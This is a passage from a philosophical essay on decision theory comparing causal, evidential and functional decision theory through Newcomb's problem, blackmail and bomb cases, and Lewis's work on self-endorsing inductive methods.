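FDT therefore recommends drinking from the vial, while CDT and EDT recommend against it. The parallel between the two problems may help people who feel sure about one and unsure about the other, but it gives neither side an independent argument.

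### A standard for choices and a way of making them

Causal decision theorists can state Parfit's defence more precisely by separating two things that the name "CDT" covers. A *criterion of rightness* specifies what makes a choice rational, while a *decision procedure* is a process an agent uses to choose. CDT's criterion, $R_{CDT}$, is that an act is rational only if no alternative has causal effects with a higher expected utility. Its procedure, $P_{CDT}$, is to estimate the causal effects of each option, every time, and take the best one.

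A person who accepts $R_{CDT}$ need not want to run $P_{CDT}$, or to build a machine that runs it. Adopting a procedure is itself an act, and $R_{CDT}$ judges it like any other, by its effects. These are its verdicts on the agent who hears about Newcomb's problem on Monday:

| What she does | Monday's act | Wednesday's act | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopts a one-boxing rule, then takes one box | Rational | Irrational | $990,000 |
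| Keeps $P_{CDT}$, then takes both boxes | Irrational | Rational | $11,000 |

The verdicts do not contradict one another, since they concern different acts with different effects. But whatever she does, she will act irrationally at least once, and it may seem unfair to demand something she can't achieve. Parfit considers the same complaint about Kate, a writer who thinks her own happiness is what matters for her. Her strongest desire is to write good books. It drives her to work until she collapses and is depressed for a while, and by her own theory working that hard is irrational. But if she cared less about her books, she would find the work boring and be even less happy, so it would also be irrational to get rid of the desire.

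Kate can't have the best set of desires and also always act rationally. But on any given evening she could stop working, in the sense that only her desires prevent her. Parfit thinks this is the sense that matters when we say that people ought to do something only if they can. On this view, the theory never requires an impossible act, although no one could meet all its requirements together. A one-boxer on Wednesday is in Kate's position, because nothing stops her from taking the second box except the rule she was right to adopt.

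Once the two senses of "CDT" are separated, premise 1 becomes the claim that $R_{CDT}$ is correct only if it recommends adopting $P_{CDT}$. This does not follow from the idea of a criterion, so a critic has to add it as a further assumption.

Yudkowsky and Soares present FDT as a normative principle for action. A causal theorist who went further and called it merely a good procedure, and so not a rival to $R_{CDT}$, would be contradicting them. They also point out that a decision theory's formula can be read in several ways, including as a constraint on how an agent should assess her options and as an algorithm she could follow step by step. Taken as a criterion, FDT implies that a person who sees a full transparent box and leaves the other $1,000 behind has chosen rationally, while $R_{CDT}$ implies that she hasn't. The two conflict over the choice in front of the boxes, even though both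 would have recommended beforehand that she become a one-boxer.

Many people find it obvious that a rational person never does something she knows will leave her worse off than an alternative would. The case also shows that this principle can conflict with premise 1. In front of a full transparent box, the principle requires taking both boxes. But before the forecast, any criterion that ranks rules by their expected results prefers a rule of taking one box, by $979,000. So no such criterion can satisfy both the principle and premise 1. Causal theorists give up premise 1, and functional theorists give up the principle. One could also conclude that no criterion is uniquely correct. Self-abandonment would then have nothing to refute, and the remaining question would be which procedure to use.

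### What the separation does not protect

Critics of CDT have three answers to this defence, and they do not all hit the same target.

One answer is that CDT needs self-modification to do well by its own standard. A follower of CDT has to foresee the problem and change herself before she reaches the boxes, which a follower of FDT doesn't need to do. This is a drawback of $P_{CDT}$, but anyone who accepts $R_{CDT}$ can agree and recommend a different procedure. Critics add that praising CDT makes it harder for people to give up two-boxing when they should. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly ask us to imagine hiding decision theory textbooks from people we love, in case they come to believe the "correct" theory and do worse. That would be strange, but we would have the same reason to hide the books if the true theory were self-effacing, so the example doesn't settle whether the theory is true.

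Another answer is that Son of CDT, the successor CDT would choose, is a patchwork. It takes one box from some predictors and two from others, depending on what its creation could influence. This also affects ordinary cooperation. In a problem that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, an agent can pay $1,000 to vote, and she receives $1,000,000 if she and nine others all vote. Ten followers of FDT who know that they reason alike will all vote. An agent running Son of CDT gives no weight to this likeness, whenever it arose, unless her change of rule affected how the others decide. Otherwise, she votes only if she already thinks there is more than a 0.1% chance that the other nine will.

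An untidy rule is weak evidence against the criterion that selects it. For example, the single aim of preventing road deaths can justify a long and complicated highway code. Someone might instead object that Son of CDT treats two equally well-informed predictors differently. That objection does apply to $R_{CDT}$, because the difference comes from the $R_{CDT}$ claim that only causal effects matter. But this is the original disagreement about Newcomb's problem, and CDT's recommendation of a successor does not strengthen the objection.

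The last answer is that the successor still loses money. In Newcomb's problem, the causal theorist can advise adopting another rule on Monday, and that rule wins the million. She has no such advice against the retro blackmailer, who works from the agent's original code. $R_{CDT}$ recommends turning down the patch, and the agent loses $100 million that a follower of FDT would have kept. Separating the criterion from the procedure does not help here, because the loss follows from the criterion's own recommendation about self-modification.

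So this answer does count against $R_{CDT}$, if losing money counts against a criterion at all. But it has nothing to do with self-abandonment, because the complaint in Retro Blackmail is that CDT *fails* to recommend the change that would have saved the agent. The two answers that do rely on CDT recommending its own replacement count mainly against $P_{CDT}$, which its defenders were already willing to give up. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves think their argument from commitment has force because FDT's followers end up richer. A causal theorist will reply that wealth is a poor measure of rationality when an agent's choice could not have affected what she was offered.

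## Does the test presuppose the theories it favours?

A causal theorist can accept every calculation in the case against CDT and still object to *when* her critics ask the question. Take Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Let each theory compare two rules: take only box B whatever you see, and take both boxes whatever you see. The rule that comes out on top depends on the moment of asking:

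| Theory | Before the forecast | After the forecast, boxes still covered | After seeing that B is full |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | One box | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| EDT | One box | One box | Both boxes |
| FDT | One box | One box | One box |

Followers of CDT and EDT take both boxes once they can see them. If we evaluate the choice only at that point, all three theories endorse what their followers do. CDT and EDT fail because the test also includes an earlier evaluation, and treats it as a reason to doubt the later one.

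### The authority of an earlier standpoint

The objection is that the test begs the question. CDT and EDT evaluate an act using the agent's credences when she acts, while the test evaluates a whole policy using credences she had earlier. Someone who thinks that only present credences matter will see nothing wrong if an agent's choice on Wednesday conflicts with her ranking on Monday. An updateless theory keeps one standpoint throughout, so it can hardly fail such a test.

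The usual reply is that the test judges each theory by its own standard. On Monday, CDT's formula does rank the one-boxing rule higher, without any added assumption from the critic. But to criticise two-boxing on Wednesday, the critic must also assume that Monday's ranking still counts then, and CDT's own standard implies that it doesn't.

If the causal theorist simply insists on present credences, her opponents can accuse her of begging the question too. As Meacham told his critics, that demand assumes that theories like his are false.

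It is hard to find a neutral reason to prefer one standpoint. The agent knows more on Wednesday, and we normally trust the better informed judgement, but she can influence more on Monday, including the forecast. We can't use ordinary decisions to settle which advantage matters, because in cases like the umbrella the best plan today is also the one that looks best tomorrow. The two standpoints conflict only when something depends on what the agent would do, and those are the cases in dispute.

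MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) uses an example to show how much a ranking of decision theories depends on what the person ranking them knows. Yudkowsky and Soares had argued that we would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT. Suppose a long-dead predictor has filled her boxes. A parent who doesn't know what is in them should hope she follows EDT or FDT, since one-boxers usually find the million, but a parent who has looked inside should hope she follows CDT, because she will then get $1,000 more whatever he saw. Both parents want the best for her and neither has made a mistake, so their shared aim doesn't settle whose ranking to use.

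There is also more than one earlier standpoint. Greene raises this problem for the causal version of Meacham's theory, in which an agent ranks policies by the credences she ought to have with no evidence. Such an agent doesn't know whether the forecast has happened yet. A one-boxing rule gains her about $1,000,000 if the forecast is still to come and the predictor is nearly perfect, but loses her $1,000 if the forecast is over. She should therefore adopt the rule only if she gives a probability above about 0.1% to living before the forecast. Greene doubts that we can say what probability someone with no evidence should give to being at one date rather than another.

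*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) accepts the earlier standpoint's advice but moves it out of decision theory. It treats following the advice as something like cooperating with one's past self, and claims that this yields the same recommendations in practice. This may well make the recommendations easier to accept. But it also concedes most of the causal theorist's position, since a person could fail to cooperate with her past self without choosing irrationally.

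### "Why ain'cha rich?"

The oldest argument against two-boxing is that if two-boxers were so smart, they would be rich. Gibbard and Harper instead drew the moral that if a good predictor rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich. Lewis (1981), himself a two-boxer, concluded with regret in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* that one-boxers don't have to accept that moral.

Lewis imagines that the predictor changes sides. From now on, he puts the million in box B exactly when he predicts that the agent will make the choice that is irrational *according to EDT*. Let $m_1$ be the agent's credence that B is full given that she takes one box, and $m_2$ her credence that it is full given that she takes both. EDT favours one-boxing when

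$$1{,}000{,}000\,m_1 > 1{,}000{,}000\,m_2 + 1{,}000, \qquad\text{that is, when } m_1 - m_2 > 0.001$$

Suppose that one-boxing is irrational. The predictor then rewards it, so $m_1$ is close to 1 and $m_2$ is close to 0, and EDT favours one-boxing. Likewise, if two-boxing is irrational, he rewards it and EDT favours it. If the choices are tied, neither is irrational, so he never leaves the million. Two-boxing is then $1,000 better, so the choices are not tied. Each supposition leads to a contradiction, so no predictor could reward the irrational choice while the agent knew he was doing so.

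A predictor can reward choices that are irrational according to CDT, because money already in a box doesn't change what an act would cause. One-boxers can therefore consistently say that an act is rational because it predictably comes with riches, and two-boxers can consistently deny this. Lewis called this disagreement a standoff.

His proof concerns what the agent expects when she chooses. With transparent boxes, a follower of EDT expects *beforehand* that one-boxers will get rich, but takes both boxes once she has looked inside. Meacham thinks the argument gets its force from this pattern, in which a theory's ideal followers expect in advance to do better by one act and then perform another. On Meacham's version, EDT is as vulnerable as CDT. Whether the vulnerability matters again depends on how much authority the earlier expectation has.

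The two sides needn't disagree about any facts. In a dialogue in *Riches and Rationality*, Erica takes one box and Chloe takes two. Erica agrees that she would have been $1,000 richer if she had taken both, whatever the forecast was, but she still asks why Chloe isn't rich. Erica compares people who chose differently and found different boxes, while Chloe compares two choices made in front of the same boxes.

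Functional theorists sometimes need Chloe's kind of comparison too. MacAskill points out that a predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. Suppose there are equal numbers of each, 90% of Scots and 10% of the English take one box, and the predictor fills the box for every Scot and for nobody else. One-boxers then average $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000. But the predictor never considers how any individual decides, so on the natural reading FDT recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does. Anyone who accepts that recommendation has to explain why the one-boxers' wealth isn't evidence for one-boxing here, and will say that their choices didn't get them the full boxes, which is what causal theorists have always said about Newcomb's problem.

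Greene recasts the dispute as a question about experimental design. A pharmacologist varies the treatment and holds everything else fixed. In Newcomb's problem, we could vary the *act* and hold fixed whatever the act doesn't influence. The contents of the boxes then stay the same, and two-boxing earns $1,000 more. Or we could vary the *decision theory* the agent follows, from the time she could first adopt it. The predictor then responds to the difference, and agents whose theories recommend one-boxing earn more. Both experiments measure causal effects, so someone who thinks only causes matter can still favour one-boxing.

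Greene calls theories built to do well in the experiment on decision theories "success-first". He prefers that experiment mainly because he thinks it would be odd for an agent's rationality to make her do worse once we remove all differences in goals, abilities, beliefs and luck. A causal theorist can accept that rational agents end up poorer here, and treat an empty box as one of the circumstances they have to make the best of.

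In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), Schwarz doubts that FDT "outperforms" CDT in any neutral sense. Suppose someone can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and will never be in such a position again. Among people who have received the demand, those who pay do far better than those who refuse. Over whole lifetimes, refusers may do better because they receive fewer demands. Schwarz accepts that an engineer designing an agent should count these lifetime effects. But he prefers to test a theory by how well it does across many decision problems, however the agent came to face them. He concedes that he can't prove his test is better, and thinks that neither side has neutral premises.

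Even by the engineer's measure, good results don't require a different decision theory. Schwarz would build an agent that follows CDT and cares about others. In his version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a woman and her clone each get five years in prison if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets ten years. If the woman minds her clone's years as much as her own, she wants to minimise their total. When the clone stays silent, the total is two years if she stays silent and ten if she confesses. When the clone confesses, the total is ten either way. CDT therefore recommends silence unless she is certain that the clone will confess. Similarly, an agent proud enough to prefer ruin to submission has a reason under CDT to refuse blackmail.

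Schwarz also describes a case in which he thinks followers of FDT do worse. A man is sure that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, the man might never have been born, so FDT recommends having them. A follower of CDT in his place stays childless and is happier. A functional theorist could reply that this comparison leaves out all the people who would never have been born if FDT advised against having children. But the two sides disagree about whether those people belong in the comparison.

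### Choosing the bomb

MacAskill's best-known objection to FDT is a case where the better policy requires an agent to choose certain death. She must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will slowly burn her to death if she takes it. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated her and put the bomb in Left if and only if the simulation took Right. The predictor errs only once in a trillion trillion cases, and she left a note explaining that she predicted Right, so the bomb is in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never meet another predictor.

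Let *D* be the sum of money whose loss would be as bad for the agent as this death. The question is what she would do on seeing the bomb. Judged before the prediction, her expected losses in dollars are

$$\text{take Left: } 10^{-24} D, \qquad \text{take Right: about } 100$$

Taking Left is the better policy as long as *D* is below $10^{26}$ dollars. Anyone who would cross a road to save $100 values her life at far less than $10^{26}$ dollars. If *D* is $10 million, the policy of taking Left costs the agent $10^{-17}$ dollars on average. FDT therefore recommends Left, even though she can see the bomb. CDT and EDT recommend paying the $100.

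MacAskill thinks this violates *Guaranteed Payoffs*, his name for a principle that any plausible theory should respect. Under this principle, an agent who is certain what state the world is in and what each act would bring her should choose the act with the highest payoff. He says a similar principle for near-certainty would serve just as well, in reply to the objection that no careful reasoner is ever completely certain about such things.

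Guaranteed Payoffs is neutral between CDT and EDT, because the two theories agree once nothing is uncertain. But it isn't neutral about the standpoint from which to judge a choice, since it refers to what the agent is certain of *now*. Followers of FDT already violate it when they see a million dollars in box B and leave the $1,000 in the other box. The bomb case is the same kind of counterexample, but with a loss that very few people would be willing to accept.

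Demski, replying to MacAskill, argues that taking Left is optimal given the probabilities that define the problem. He thinks the description of a decision problem should include a definite procedure for putting agents into it, and that we should judge agents by how they do under the whole procedure. An agent who would take Left nearly always finds it empty and keeps both her life and her $100. She dies only in the rare case where it isn't empty.

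MacAskill doubts that prior expectations are a sensible measure. Suppose someone expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has now tried both and prefers hummus. Her prior favours avocado, but she should obviously eat the hummus. Demski answers that updateless theories use the prior to rank *policies*, and the best policy is to eat whichever sandwich one turns out to like. If she was 60% confident that she would prefer avocado, and the sandwich she prefers is worth 1 and the other 0, then by her prior, always choosing avocado has an expected value of 0.6 and choosing by taste has an expected value of 1. This answers the sandwich objection but doesn't help with the bomb, where the best policy does conflict with what the agent now knows.

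The rarity of the case explains why the policy was a good one to have, but once the agent sees the bomb, she is certain to die if she takes Left. The conflict also arises when the predictor errs more often. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time and puts a $5,000 fine in Left instead of a bomb. An agent who would take Left on seeing the fine loses 0.01 × $5,000, or $50, on average. One who would take Right loses 0.99 × $100, or $99. FDT therefore recommends Left again, and one in a hundred of its followers will see the fine and take Left anyway, paying $5,000 when Right would have cost $100. So a defender of FDT has to reject Guaranteed Payoffs even in cases that are not especially rare.

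The set-up must specify what the simulated agent sees, a question one of MacAskill's readers raised. If the simulated agent sees an empty Left box, the best policy is to take Left when it is empty and Right when it contains a bomb. The predictor then foresees Left and leaves the bomb out. If she makes her one mistake in a trillion trillion, the real agent sees the bomb, takes Right, pays $100 and lives. In this version, an updateless theory recommends the same choice as MacAskill, so his objection requires the simulated agent to see a bomb too.

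*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) defends FDT by assuming that the agent and the predictor depend on the same decision procedure. MacAskill allows for this link when he explains why FDT recommends Left. He objects that it should not matter to someone who can already see the bomb, so pointing it out again doesn't answer him.

### How much does passing prove?

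Even if we accept the test, we could make any list of acts pass it by adding a clause that ranks the resulting theory first. To exclude such theories, we could require a theory to rank its possible successors by the same principle it uses to rank acts.

That requirement doesn't exclude much. Even a perverse agent who always *minimises* expected utility meets it. In the umbrella example, the worst of her four plans is to carry the umbrella only if the forecast is dry, which has an expected utility of −4.4. If the forecast is for rain, she leaves the umbrella at home, since −8 is worse than −2. If it is dry, she carries it, since −2 is worse than −1. So she follows the plan that she ranks highest by her own standard. The backward induction that shows why an ordinary maximiser endorses herself works equally well for her. Son of CDT is a less absurd example, since it endorses itself and still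 pays the retro blackmailer.

Lewis studied this problem for rules of belief in *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971). An *inductive method* determines how confident one should be in each hypothesis on given evidence. We can also use it to estimate the accuracy of inductive methods, including itself. Lewis calls a method *immodest* if, by its own estimate, no rival is more accurate. He borrows the example of a fortune-teller who claims her crystal ball is reliable because she looked into it to check and the answer was yes. Her method is immodest but deserves no trust.

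Lewis tested a family of methods that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had described. Each method adds an imaginary sample of size λ to the real one. Suppose an urn holds black and white balls, and the only one drawn so far is black. With λ = 2, we imagine one more black ball and one white ball, so the probability that the next ball is black is 2/3. With λ = 0, we imagine none, so the probability is 1, and we would be certain of the next ball's colour after seeing just one.

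Lewis calculated that exactly one method in the family is immodest on any given evidence, and was troubled to find that it is sometimes the rash one with λ = 0. But his calculation included a method's accuracy in circumstances that the evidence had already ruled out. If we leave those out, *every* method in the family is immodest on any evidence. The reason is simple. Suppose a method's own estimate of some quantity *X* is *E(X)*. By that method's reckoning, the expected squared error of any guess *a* is

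$$E\big[(X-a)^2\big] = \text{Var}(X) + \big(E(X)-a\big)^2$$

where Var(*X*), the variance, doesn't depend on the guess. The error is smallest when *a* equals *E(X)*, so the method always expects its own estimates to do best. Self-endorsement can't distinguish the cautious methods from the rash one.

Lewis nevertheless held that immodesty is *necessary* for trust. Suppose that someone relies on a method by which a rival is estimated to be more accurate. If she trusts the method and wants to be accurate, she should switch her trust to the rival. Immodesty is therefore a condition of what he calls "stable trust". We must then choose among the immodest methods on other grounds.

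This supports requiring reflective stability of the procedure an agent is going to keep using, but it is less clear that it supports requiring it of the standard by which we judge acts. An inductive method that rates a rival as more accurate gives us reason to doubt its estimates. When CDT recommends a one-boxing rule on Monday, it gives us no such reason to doubt its assessment of two-boxing, because the rule is worth having only for its effect on the forecast.

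### Which theory should do the judging?

If several theories pass, we need a further way to choose between them. Lewis compares our position to that of a shopper in a world where each consumer magazine ranks the consumer magazines. She would need to know which magazine to trust before she could use any of the rankings.

Decision theories rank one another in the same way. The agent described earlier can rewrite itself at 7 p.m. and will face one predictor who copied its code at 6 p.m. and another who will copy it at 8 p.m. Under CDT, Son of CDT is the best successor, and a successor that takes one box from both predictors wastes $1,000. Under EDT, the successor that takes one box from both is better by $979,000. To choose between these rankings, we need a further standard, and someone can ask why we should prefer that standard to its rivals. If we answer with yet another standard, the question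 arises again.

We could stop the regress by evaluating each theory only by its own standard, but then Son of CDT, EDT's successor and the perverse minimiser can all pass. We could instead measure success directly, but then we have to choose between Greene's two experiments, and defenders of CDT and FDT choose differently.

Agreement among the judges would also stop it. Before the forecast in Newcomb's problem, CDT, EDT and FDT all rank a one-boxing rule above a two-boxing rule, so we can recommend adopting the one-boxing rule without first deciding which theory is right. But they agree only while the agent can still influence the forecast. They disagree about the 6 p.m. predictor and about whether someone who adopted the rule acts rationally when she follows it.

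That leaves judgements about particular cases. Meacham relies on them openly when he defends his cohesive theory, as does MacAskill when he asks whether anyone should take the box with the bomb. Such judgements can end the regress for someone who is sure of them. But people's judgements about these cases conflict, and letting each theory assess itself was appealing because it seemed to make such judgements unnecessary.
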